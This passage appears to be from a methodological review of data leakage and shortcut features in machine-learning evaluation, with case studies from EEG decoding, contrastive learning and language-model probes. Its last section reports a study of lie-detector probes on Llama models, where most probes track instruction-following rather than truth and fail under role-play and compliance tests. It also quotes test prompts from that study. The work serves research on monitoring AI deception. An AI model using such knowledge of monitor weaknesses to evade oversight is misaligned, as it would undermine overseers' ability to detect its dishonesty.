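Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, compared two ways of splitting a public dataset in which thirty people carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and climbing up and down stairs. They trained random forests (collections of decision trees that vote on the answer) to recognise the activity from 2.56 seconds of motion data. The error rate was about 2% when they split the data by recording, even with only two people in the dataset, but when they split it by person, the rate rose to 27% with two people and about 7% with thirty.

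Every participant did all six activities, so recognising a person did not reveal the label. Splitting by recording presumably helped the classifier because it had been trained on other recordings of the same person walking or sitting.

They also simulated patients and healthy people so they could compare both splits with the true error on ten further simulated people. Splitting by person gave an error close to the true one, while splitting by recording gave an error that was far too low. The gap was largest when there were few people, who are easier to tell apart.

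Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes and found that 28 (45%) had split their data by recording. The median error rate was 5.6% in those studies and 13.0% in the ones that split by person. The studies worked on different problems, so the difference only roughly indicates how much the leak inflates accuracy. Other researchers cited the two groups about equally often. Saeb and colleagues also warn that researchers very often tune their settings to minimise error on the whole dataset, which leaks information even if the split is clean.

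Little, Varoquaux and colleagues debated the remedy, splitting the data by person, in an accompanying review, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (2017). Little argued that people can differ so much that leaving one out removes part of the pattern a classifier needs, so splitting by person may overstate the error. He also pointed out that splitting by person doesn't remove confounds. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a classifier that detects age will do well on new people too.

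Varoquaux argued that the right split depends on the claim. A method for diagnosing new patients needs to be tested on people who weren't in the training data, while a method for predicting the course of one patient's illness needs to be tested on that patient's later recordings. He and his colleagues had held out whole sites to find out whether a diagnosis from brain images would carry over to other hospitals. He also advised against testing on one person at a time, because such small test sets give poor estimates of the error.

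Little's first objection matters most for the size of an effect. A poor score on new people may underestimate what a probe could learn from a larger and more varied group. But validating a probe on people who were also in its training data doesn't test whether the relation holds for anyone else. In either case, Little's suggestion to try both splits is useful, because an unexpected gap between them is a sign that the classifier may be recognising people.

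### Decoding pictures or decoding the time of day

In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that a network could tell from EEG which of 40 classes of object a person was looking at. It was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Six volunteers each saw 2,000 pictures, for half a second per picture. All 50 pictures in each class were shown in a single block, and the split put pictures from every block in the training, validation and test sets.

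Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, argued that the network had learned to recognise the block rather than the picture. On the released data, the original network scored 93.7%. It still scored 92.9% when it received only one millisecond of signal, taken from a random moment while the picture was on screen. A response to a picture would change over time, so this suggests that the network relied on something that stayed constant.

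When the team trained on five volunteers and tested on the sixth, accuracy fell to about 3%. This doesn't settle the matter, because a real response to pictures might differ too much between people to carry over. Splitting the data within one person couldn't settle it either, because each class had only one block, and holding out that block would remove the whole class from the training set.

Li and colleagues therefore made new recordings of one volunteer, who saw the same pictures once in blocks and once in random order. The table shows a linear classifier's accuracy on these recordings without filtering.

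| Order of pictures | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One class per block | Class of the picture | 100% |
| Random | Class of the picture | 2.7% |
| Random | An arbitrary label for each block | 100% |

In the last row, each block contained a mixture of pictures, so the labels were unrelated to what the volunteer saw. The classifier could still identify the labels perfectly, because windows from every block were in both the training and the test set.

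Spampinato and colleagues had also used their EEG representations to build an image classifier, and its good results seemed to support the decoding. Li and colleagues replaced the EEG representations with random vectors that were merely more alike within a class than between classes. On a second set of images, their classifier was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 94.9% for one that skipped this step. The original classifier's success was therefore not evidence that the EEG contained visual information.

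In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues conceded that slow drift had inflated the original accuracy because they had inadvertently used unfiltered data. They maintained, however, that it explained only part of the result. When they kept only frequencies between 55 and 95 Hz, the original network scored 21.8% and their newest one 48.8%, both far above the 2.5% expected by chance.

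They also tested the trained networks on the ten seconds of blank screen between blocks. If the networks relied on drift, they should have assigned these moments to the class just before or just after. The networks did so 3.8% to 9.1% of the time, when chance is 5%. The team also made its own random-order recordings and gave each block an arbitrary label. With one choice of filter, their newest network scored 15.8% on these labels, compared with 40.5% on the real classes in the block design. They attributed Li and colleagues' much higher scores to the length of the sessions, which ran more than 23 minutes with no reported breaks. In their view, volunteers would have stopped paying attention, leaving little in the signal except drift.

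These are fair objections to Li and colleagues' estimate of how much drift the original data contained. But the 48.8% result could still reflect leakage, because Palazzo and colleagues kept the original split, which put pictures from the same block in both the training and test sets. Filtering removes slow changes in voltage, but the strength of fast activity can also change slowly, for instance with muscle tension. The blank-screen test would miss any feature of a block that is present only while pictures are shown.

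Both laboratories found accuracy at chance when the pictures were shown in random order with their correct labels. Palazzo and colleagues argue that random order weakens the brain's response. That may be true, but their only positive evidence comes from a design that cannot separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the block. An experiment could separate them by showing each class in several blocks, well apart in time, and holding out whole blocks for testing.

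For *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put EEG caps on ten watermelons and recorded each for more than an hour. They cut up and labelled the recordings as if they came from three well-known experiments on pictures, emotions and attention to speech. With a random split, a small network identified the assigned picture class, out of 40, with 88.8% accuracy. In the emotion design, accuracy was 88.7% with a random split and 24.7% (chance level) when the team held out whole stretches of recording. They also gave picture labels to recordings of ten people listening to speech, and the network identified these labels with 69.8% accuracy.

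Drift alone can therefore produce very high accuracy with this kind of split. We can't infer from the watermelon recordings how much drift contributed to any particular human experiment, since scalp recordings may drift more or less. A more recent audit, *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025), applies the same control to the emotion dataset DEAP. It divides a watermelon recording into 40 one-minute trials with random labels, so any accuracy reliably above chance must come from the evaluation method.

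### Text decoders that do as well on noise

An evaluation can give away the answer even when the data split is clean. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) re-examined a system that turns EEG from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles into text in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*. The system feeds the EEG into BART, a language model that writes the sentence word by word. No sentence appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. But in the original evaluation, the model received the true previous words at every step, a practice called teacher forcing. A good language model can often guess the next word from those alone.

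The team trained the system on either EEG or random numbers, then tested each version on both. They did the same with T5, another language model. The scores below are BLEU-1, roughly the share of generated words that also appear in the correct sentence.

| Trained on / tested on | BART, true words supplied | BART, own words only | T5, own words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG / EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 | 16.6 |
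| EEG / noise | 39.3 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Noise / EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| Noise / noise | 39.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 |

BART did slightly better when it never received any EEG. When the models weren't given the true words, their output often began with "He was", whatever the person had read. The only hint of a signal came from T5. After training on EEG, it scored 1.2 points lower when tested on noise, and 1.1 points lower in the same test with a second selection of reading material. Jo and colleagues give no error bars, so these drops could be a weak effect or luck.

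Validation loss has the same weakness, because a language model's cross-entropy normally measures how well it predicts each word from the true words before it. The loss on new sentences can fall just because the model gets better at predicting film reviews. A fairer baseline for such a decoder is the loss of the same model trained on noise instead of EEG, and only a validation loss below that is evidence of information in the EEG. Supplying the true words does not bias this comparison.

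*A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) lists the checks that Jo and colleagues later recommended, including a noise baseline, testing without the true words, and reporting confidence intervals and effect sizes. According to *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), several representative systems still need the true words at test time, and without them their output is too poor to assess meaningfully.

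### Repeated items in language datasets

Edge probing is a widely used set of tests in which a probe labels a word or phrase, or the relation between two of them, using only a language model's vectors. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) checked 17 edge probing datasets for test items that also occur in the training data. If "Google" is always an organisation in the training data, for example, a probe can label it correctly just by recognising the word.

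Ray Choudhury and Kalra report that this kind of lookup solves 97.1% of the part-of-speech test items in the Penn Treebank, 70.5% of the test items for names in another corpus, and only 3.4% in a dataset of relations between nouns. The first figure looks too high for a true lookup, since Zhang and Bowman found that giving each word its most frequent tag is right only 89.9% of the time in the same corpus. Ray Choudhury and Kalra may have counted a test word as solved if it had the correct tag at least once in training.

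They then removed these repeated items from the test sets and compared BERT with a copy with random weights. For parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, a linear probe's accuracy fell from about 97% to 83% on the trained model and from about 66% to 25% on the random one. Accuracy fell more on the random model than on the trained one in 11 of the 17 datasets. They concluded that repeated items, more than the probes themselves, explain why random networks often score almost as well as trained ones.

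The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Removing the items that a lookup gets right leaves the ones it gets wrong, so a probe that relies on word identity is bound to do badly on them. Holding out whole words, whatever their labels, would be a fairer test. The filter also did not always produce a gap. On the task of telling whether two words in the Penn Treebank are grammatically linked, linear probes scored 64.5% on the trained BERT and 63.1% on the random one, even without the repeated items.

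Ray Choudhury and Kalra also doubt that large datasets require probes based on code length. They argue that the code length for the probe's weights depends on the number of weights and examples, not on the representation. That may be true, but the rest of the code length depends on how well the probe predicts the labels, which varies with the representation.

### Validation accuracy below chance

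A random split can also make validation accuracy too low. Suppose a dataset contains ten statements about India, five true and five false, and a researcher randomly picks two for validation. If both are true, three true and five false statements remain for training. A probe that picks up on the word "India" will learn to answer "false" and get both validation statements wrong. If both are false, it will learn to answer "true" and again get both wrong. If there is one of each, the training statements are balanced and the probe will do no better than chance.

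The researcher drew the training and validation sets from one balanced pool, so a chance surplus of true statements in one set means a shortage in the other. The two validation statements have the same label 44% of the time, so the probe's expected accuracy is 28%, even though the word "India" has no relation to truth in the full dataset.

A leaked data split probably explains some puzzling results from linear probes trained to detect XORs of features, meaning whether exactly one of two properties holds. The probes used activations from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and some scored below 50% on validation data when the model's weights were shuffled. The researcher had pooled two datasets of about 1,500 statements each, one about cities and the other containing negated statements of the same kind, and trained on a random 80%. The activations had 5,120 dimensions, more than twice the number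 of training examples, so the probes could easily fit small imbalances in individual words. Scores far below 50% did not recur with a different dataset of 10,000 examples.

A score well below chance suggests a problem with the split, which may hide a weak signal that would otherwise have raised the score above 50%. Larger datasets reduce the problem, as does drawing the training and validation examples independently from a much larger source. Holding out every statement about India also works, because the word "India" then never appears in both sets. A permutation test with the same split accounts for the bias if each shuffle keeps the same balance of labels within each group of statements, because the shuffled runs then have the same bias.

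### Checks for each kind of leak

| Possible leak | Check |
|---|---|
| Duplicates and recurring items | Hold out all copies of an item together |
| Several recordings of one person or session | Hold out whole people or sessions, and compare with a random split |
| Neighbouring moments | Hold out whole blocks, or give each block an arbitrary label |
| Preprocessing fitted on all the data | Shuffle the labels and rerun everything from the first step |
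| Repeated use of the test set | Score the final probe once on data that nobody has used |
| True answers in the input | Retrain with noise in place of the signal |

The shuffle has to preserve the suspected leak, as in the mismatched EEG test. In the example of 100 people, shuffling the labels between people while still splitting by recording gives close to 100% accuracy every time, which exposes the leak.

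If a probe does as well on arbitrary labels or noise as on the real data, the original result is about as likely without real structure as with it. The result is then almost worthless as evidence, but the failed check does not show that there is no signal. One split of the smartphone data had a leak, but the classifier still recognised activities in new people with an error rate of 7%, compared with 83% for guessing.

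In the picture experiments, the chance-level scores on random-order recordings are some evidence that the recordings contain no response these methods can decode. But the scores come from one volunteer in Li and colleagues' 2018 experiments and six in Palazzo and colleagues' reply, so both teams could easily have missed a weak response.

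## Experiments on shortcut features

Holding out whole people, sessions or items removes leaks but not shortcut features, because a shortcut also works on the held-out examples. In the earlier example of a clinic that records patients and healthy volunteers on different machines, a probe that detects the machine will classify new people as accurately as those in its training data, so its training and validation losses will fall together.

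Shuffling the labels and checking the first-pass loss don't expose the shortcut either, because the loss curves are about equally probable whether the probe detects the machine or the disease (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Telling these explanations apart requires examples for which they imply different results, such as patients recorded on the volunteers' machine.

### Colour fringes that reveal a patch's position

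In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network on unlabelled photographs. Given two square patches from one photograph, the network had to choose which of eight positions the second occupied relative to the first, such as above it or to its lower right. They hoped that this task would require recognising objects and their parts.

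They expected some shortcuts. A line or texture that continues from one patch into the next reveals how the patches are arranged, so they left a gap of about half a patch between the two and shifted each at random by up to 7 pixels. They noticed another shortcut when they compared the patches' vectors and found that some were similar to those of patches from the same place in other photographs, whatever the patches showed.

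The cause was chromatic aberration. A lens focuses different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras the green part of the image is shrunk towards the centre relative to the red and blue parts. This separates green from magenta by an amount that depends on the position in the photograph. A network can use that separation to locate each patch and solve the puzzle without recognising anything.

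To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict the position of a single patch. On the 10% of images where it did best, its root-mean-square error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the green–magenta component from every pixel. With $a = (-1, 2, -1)$ as the green–magenta direction in red, green and blue, a colour $c$ becomes

$$c' = c - \frac{a\cdot c}{a\cdot a}\,a.$$

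Pure green $(0,1,0)$ becomes the grey $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, and pure magenta $(1,0,1)$ becomes a lighter grey, while the difference between a pixel's red and blue values stays the same. The position error rose to 0.321, so more than half of the network's advantage over guessing disappeared. The remaining advantage could come from scene content, leftover fringes or the choice of the best 10% of images. Replacing two of the three colour channels with noise instead worked about as well.

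After the fix, the network solved the puzzle 39.5% of the time on training images and 40.3% on new ones, compared with 12.5% for guessing. These figures suggest that it had hardly overfitted, but they don't show whether it used shortcuts, since fringes would have helped on the new photographs too. Doersch and colleagues don't report the loss with the fringes left in. They later reused the network to detect objects, where it scored 45.7 with the green–magenta fix and 46.3 with the noise fix, compared with 39.8 for the same architecture trained from scratch. The network therefore learned something useful about objects from the puzzle, but how much the fixes contributed is unknown without a score for the uncorrected version.

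*Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) describes a gentler fix that blurs the colour channels but leaves brightness sharp. This removes fine colour fringes while keeping some broader colour patterns.

### Batch statistics that reveal the matching picture

A shortcut can also come from the network's own design. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan et al., 2019) introduced MoCo, a contrastive method that trains a network to match two altered crops of the same picture. For each crop, the network must pick the other crop from the same picture out of a large set of candidates, most of them stored from earlier batches.

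The network used batch normalisation, which rescales an example's activations by the mean and spread of the examples processed with it. The team split each batch of 256 pictures between eight processors, and each processor normalised its 32 pictures separately. Without a correction, both crops of a picture were processed with crops of the same 31 other pictures, so their batch statistics were similar. He and colleagues suggest that these statistics identified the group. Since the wrong candidates came from earlier batches, a network could use the statistics to pick out the partner without comparing the contents of the pictures. If all 256 candidates came from the current batch, the statistics would still narrow the choice to 32, which lowers the loss from 5.55 to 3.47 nats.

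He and colleagues noticed the problem because the network easily reached a low loss but did not learn good representations. They plotted its training accuracy at matching crops alongside its accuracy at classifying validation images by the classes of their nearest neighbours. The matching accuracy quickly rose above 99.9%, and the classification accuracy soon began to drop. Someone who saw only the training loss would have thought the run was going extremely well.

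They fixed this by shuffling the pictures between processors before encoding one of the two crops, then restoring the original order. The two crops of a picture were then processed alongside different pictures, so the signature no longer identified them as a pair. With this change, a linear classifier on MoCo's representations reached 60.6% accuracy on ImageNet, better than earlier methods with networks of similar size. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) lists other fixes, such as computing the statistics over the whole batch so that every candidate shares them, or using a type of normalisation that doesn't mix examples.

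Validation loss would expose this shortcut only if the batch normalisation layers switch to stored averages after training, as they usually do. The switch removes the signature, so a network that relied on it would have a high validation loss. If the researcher leaves the layers in training mode, the signature is also present in the validation batches, and training and validation loss are both low.

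### Easy features can beat predictive ones

Researchers who plant a shortcut in a dataset know which features predict the label, so they can check which ones a network uses. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built inputs from 32 binary digits. The first 16 digits contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 contained a hard feature that requires an XOR computation, which a linear layer can't perform. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy one matched it between 50% and 100% of the time, depending on the run.

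The experiments used small networks, each trained on 256 examples in which an easy feature and a hard feature both predicted the label. A network's reliance on one feature was measured by testing it on data in which the other no longer predicted the label. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it more than on the hard feature, even though the hard feature matched the label more often.

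The loss does not reveal this choice. An ideal predictor that used only the easy feature would have an expected loss of 0.50 nats, well below the chance loss of 0.693. One that used only the hard feature would reach 0.33, and one that used both would reach 0.25 if their errors were independent. A researcher who saw a validation loss of 0.50 would correctly conclude that the inputs predict the label, but would have no way of knowing that the network had missed the better feature. (With only 256 examples, the hard feature is also difficult to learn, so the preference might weaken with more data.)

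Hermann and Lampinen found a similar preference in images of coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape each completely determined the label, linear probes could read colour almost perfectly from the trained network but did much worse on shape. In some layers, shape was even harder to read than before training. When shape and texture each determined the label, the network favoured shape. This order of preference (colour, then shape, then texture) matched how well probes could read the features from an untrained network. Probing an untrained network can therefore hint, with little compute, at which shortcut training will favour.

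Probes could also read features that the network did not need. In the experiment with zeros and ones, they read the easy feature with fairly high accuracy even when it had no relation to the label.

### Competing features in contrastive learning

In contrastive learning, anything that two views of an item share can help a model match them. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, which can help the model pair them without recognising any object. SimCLR therefore randomly changes the colours of each crop. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) studied what happens when such changes leave an easy shared feature intact.

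In one experiment, they placed two handwritten digits on each training image. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, while the other ranged from 20 to 80. After training, they tested how well a linear classifier could identify the *small* digit from the network's representation:

| Width of the other digit | Trained on labels | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | Untrained network |
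|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 16.5% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% | 16.6% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 16.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, placing a 60-pixel digit next to the small one was enough to lower accuracy on the small digit nearly to that of an untrained network. Accuracy on the large digit stayed above 97% throughout. The large digit apparently gave the network enough information to match the images.

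In another experiment, Chen and colleagues copied a handwritten digit onto each ImageNet photograph. As they increased the number of different digits in the training set, the representations became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. Networks trained directly on the object labels were hardly affected. However, the digits had no relation to the object labels and so were not a shortcut for that task, which means this result doesn't show that training on labels avoids shortcuts.

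In the experiment with the starkest result, the team added extra channels to each picture, containing a few random bits that were the same in both views. These few bits ruined the representations of handwritten digits and did just as much damage on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changing the batch size or the type of contrastive loss did not prevent the damage.

The arithmetic of the contrastive loss helps explain why. With eight random bits and 256 candidates, on average about one wrong candidate has the same bits as the true partner. At a low enough temperature, a network that reads only the bits can therefore lower its loss from 5.55 to about 0.57 nats. The validation loss falls just as far, and using the picture can lower the loss by less than 0.6 nats more. A larger batch contains more wrong candidates with the same bits, but the batch must double with each additional bit to keep that number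 constant.

A variational autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input instead of matching pairs, was much less affected by the extra bits.

### Does a lower contrastive loss suppress features?

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that even a perfectly minimised contrastive loss does not determine which features a network learns. An encoder, the network that turns each item into a vector, suppresses a feature if its output vectors have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. Under the proof's assumptions, and in the limit of infinitely many negatives, an encoder that suppresses a given feature can reach the same lowest possible loss as one that distinguishes all its values.

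This is because, in this limit, the loss depends only on how close the two views of an item are and how evenly the vectors of different items spread over a sphere. The proof assumes that each feature is itself spread evenly over a sphere. An encoder can then reach the minimum by outputting any one feature and ignoring the rest. This requires each feature to have so many possible values that two items almost never share one. With only ten colours, about a tenth of the candidates have the same colour as the true partner, so an encoder that used only colour could not get its loss much below $\ln(N/10)$ in a large batch.

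To see whether suppression also occurs with less ideal features, Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on the images of coloured, textured shapes and seven on photographs overlaid with handwritten digits. Encoders with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors on colour and digits but more errors on shape, texture and the objects in the photographs. Choosing the encoder with the lowest loss can therefore mean choosing a worse one for the property of interest. The correlation doesn't prove that reducing the loss within one run would damage the harder features, because the encoders had different training settings, and settings such as temperature can change both the loss and what the network learns.

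Making the matching task harder changed which features the encoders learned. At high temperatures they represented colour well and the other features badly. Lowering the temperature improved shape and texture but worsened colour, and choosing negatives similar to the true partner had the same effect. Robinson and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, the best encoder suppresses any feature shared by all the items in a comparison. For example, if the negatives all come from the same speaker as the true pair, representing the voice does not help a network find the match.

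Their remedy, implicit feature modification, trains on the average of the ordinary loss and a harder version, which subtracts $\varepsilon/\tau$ from the true partner's score and adds it to every wrong candidate's score. Here $\tau$ is the temperature and $\varepsilon$ sets the difficulty. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.2$, the true partner's lead over each wrong candidate shrinks by 1 point. This raises the loss even though the vectors have not changed, so the training curve cannot be compared with an ordinary one. The method improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, it raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1% at the best setting, a much smaller benefit than one might expect from the planted examples.

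### Two opposite rules with the same loss curve

A more direct test is to train a classifier on data in which two features always agree, then test it where they disagree. In 2026, a researcher used an automated AI system to run this test on many pairs of text features. For one pair, the training passages were either Spanish code, labelled X, or English prose, labelled Y. A classifier could predict the labels by recognising the language or by telling code from prose. The held-out passages were Spanish prose and English code.

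A simplified model shows what a linear probe will do. Suppose the average activation shifts by $+u$ for Spanish and $-u$ for English, and by $+v$ for code and $-v$ for prose. The average for Spanish code is then $u+v$, and for English prose it is $-(u+v)$, measured from their midpoint. A simple linear probe scores each passage along the direction between these averages, $u+v$. Its score for Spanish prose is

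$$(u+v)\cdot(u-v) = |u|^2 - |v|^2,$$

and for English code it is the same number with the opposite sign. The probe therefore follows whichever feature shifts the activations further.

Now take two invented representations in which $u$ and $v$ are at right angles. In representation A, language causes the larger shift ($|u|^2 = 4$, $|v|^2 = 1$), and in representation B the values are reversed. Using the scores as log-odds gives these probabilities for the label X:

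| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | A: 99.3%, B: 99.3% (training label X) | A: 95.3%, B: 4.7% |
| **English** | A: 4.7%, B: 95.3% | A: 0.7%, B: 0.7% (training label Y) |

Both probes have a loss of 0.007 nats on Spanish code and English prose, whether the passages are new or from the training set. If their scores grow in the same way during training, their loss curves are identical. The probes give opposite answers on the other two kinds of passage, Spanish prose and English code. If the researcher wanted to detect code, the loss on these passages is 0.05 nats for the probe on B and 3.05 for the probe on A, which is worse than the 0.693 from giving both answers equal probability.

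Even a validation set with some disagreements can hide the problem. If 2% of the passages are Spanish prose or English code, the probe on A gets all of them wrong but still has 98% accuracy and an average loss of 0.07 nats. Scoring those passages separately would reveal the errors.

The 2026 experiment covered 37 features in 663 pairs, with each pair matched up both ways. It used linear probes on the language model Qwen3-1.7B and fine-tuned versions of the model. The researcher gave each feature a single strength score, like a chess rating, and used the difference between two scores to predict which feature a classifier would follow. On pairs not used to fit the scores, the prediction was right 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuned models. For probes, strength depended mainly on how far the feature shifted the average activation, consistent with the simplified model.

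The language of a passage was among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest. Making the weaker feature more intense, such as by turning every sentence into a blatant lie, moved the probes towards it by only 0.22 nats on average. Margins in clear contests were 5 to 20 nats. Fine-tuned models moved by 3.7 nats.

Adding passages where the features disagreed, labelled by the weaker feature, helped correct the classifier. The number of such passages mattered more than their share of the training data. When the researcher added one whole disagreement group, such as English code, the classifier gave the intended answers on the remaining group for 69% of feature pairs. This mostly failed when one feature was much stronger than the other.

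These results are provisional. Language models wrote most of the passages and checked their labels, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right.

### From planted shortcuts to natural data

Experiments with planted shortcuts provide good evidence about cause. Chen and colleagues enlarged one digit and left everything else the same, so that change must have caused the worse representation of the other digit. One clear case is also enough to refute the claim that a low validation loss guarantees that a probe has found the intended property.

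It is much harder to infer how often this happens in natural data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their images are not fully realistic. Researchers choose planted features that are easy to control and often make them perfectly predictive, whereas natural features usually disagree on some examples. But the colour fringes and batch statistics show that shortcuts also arise without being planted. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) connects feature suppression to another natural case, CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text and can give very similar vectors to images with different meanings.

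Networks do not always prefer features in the same order. On images of coloured, textured shapes, Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on labels and found that they favoured shape over texture. Robinson and colleagues, who used contrastive learning with altered versions of such images, always found texture easier to read than shape. Which feature is easy may therefore depend on the training method as well as the data.

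Natural data also contain features that nobody has listed. A probe that passes a test on English code and Spanish prose does not rely on language alone, but it might still rely on line length or punctuation. Doersch and colleagues had guarded against continuing lines and textures before they discovered the colour fringes. They found the fringes by looking at which patches the network treated as similar, which doesn't require guessing the shortcut in advance.

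## Language-model probes tested outside their training data

A shortcut in the training data usually also works on a validation set from the same source. Researchers can look for such shortcuts by testing the probe on different data, such as text from another corpus, much longer prompts or a different kind of conversation. Several studies from 2026 tested probes on current language models this way, and many of the probes did much worse on the new data.

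### Recognising the corpus

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, asked whether language models encode how well a learner writes a foreign language. They collected 6,049 texts from nine corpora in seven languages, each labeled with a level on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C (advanced). They trained linear and nonlinear probes on the activations of seven embedding models of 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, which turn a text into a single vector.

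They scored the probes by quadratic weighted kappa. With the levels numbered from 1 to 5, and with $t_i$ as the true level of a text and $p_i$ as the predicted one,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (t_i-p_i)^2}{\text{the same sum, on average, if predictions and texts were paired at random}}.$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that gives every text the same level scores 0. The control was a classifier trained on only three surface features: text length, average sentence length and average word length.

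| | New texts from the same corpora | Texts from a new corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Three surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |

On new corpora, the probes' average score fell by about 35%, and their lead over the surface features shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned features of the corpora, such as language, topic and rating method, rather than a general dimension of proficiency.

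A probe could raise its score by recognising which corpus a text comes from, because the corpora differ in level. Nearly all the Italian texts were A2 or B1, while about three quarters of the texts in one English corpus were B2 or higher. Suppose a probe recognises only the corpus and answers B2 for the three corpora with the highest average level, A2 for the three with the lowest, and B1 for the rest. It would score about 0.35 on all the texts together. On a new corpus, it would give every text the same level and score 0.

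The two columns are therefore not quite comparable, because a probe can raise its score by telling corpora apart only in the first. The corpora also used different rating methods. Some averaged three raters' judgements, while one used the level of the learner's course, so even a perfect measure of proficiency would lose some accuracy on a new corpus. The surface features' score fell too, by 0.11. "Fail to generalize" is a little too strong for these averages, since the probes still beat both chance and the surface features on new corpora. A linear probe on the model E5-Large scored 0.520 on new corpora, compared with 0.640 on familiar ones, although these scores come from its best layer and so are partly due to luck.

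### Truth and obedience

Some probes did worse than chance on new data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception, plus a version of one that the team had adapted to chat. All were linear and differed mainly in their training data. The team chose the layer for most probes by validation score, then tested the probes on new kinds of conversation.

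The main test used role-play. The team told a language model to be, for example, a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer, and asked it yes-or-no questions on which that persona is wrong. For each of 1,486 questions, they kept a false answer the model wrote in the role and a true one it wrote as an ordinary assistant. In the first version, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could get every label right by recognising the persona prompt. In the second version, both answers followed the persona prompt.

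Three further tests separated truth from something that usually goes with it:

- **Likelihood.** The model played a game that rewarded wrong answers, so the wrong answer was always the more probable one.
- **Persona's belief.** The prompt described a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this rule and the false one, "[11]", followed it. Other prompts required round brackets, so neither kind of bracket gave away the truth.

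The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The scores are AUROCs, here the probability that a true answer ranks above a false one.

| Training data of the probe | Role-play, different prompts | Role-play, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
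| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
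| Yes and no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes and no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When truth conflicted with compliance, eight of the nine other probes fell below chance. The ninth scored 0.956, but it had ranked true answers below false ones in two of the other tests, so it seems to detect the same thing as the others with the sign reversed.

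The simplified model from the experiment on Spanish and code explains how a probe's AUROC can fall so far below 0.5. If truth and compliance always occur together in the training data, and compliance shifts the activations further, the probe tracks compliance and ranks false answers higher when the two conflict. A probe that had stopped working would have an AUROC of about 0.5, so 0.07 is evidence that this probe detects something other than truth quite reliably.

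The new probe uses the same kind of data as the chat probe in the second row, plus examples in which truth and obedience conflict. For example, the prompt orders the model to answer "No" to every question, then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, so "Yes" is true but disobedient. Because the team designed the training data to separate truth from compliance and likelihood, the perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising. The role-play score of 0.976 is better evidence because the training data contained no personas, although role-play with the same prompt also puts truth and obedience in conflict. The probe averaged at least 0.900 in both role-play tests on Llama and on each of two Gemma models.

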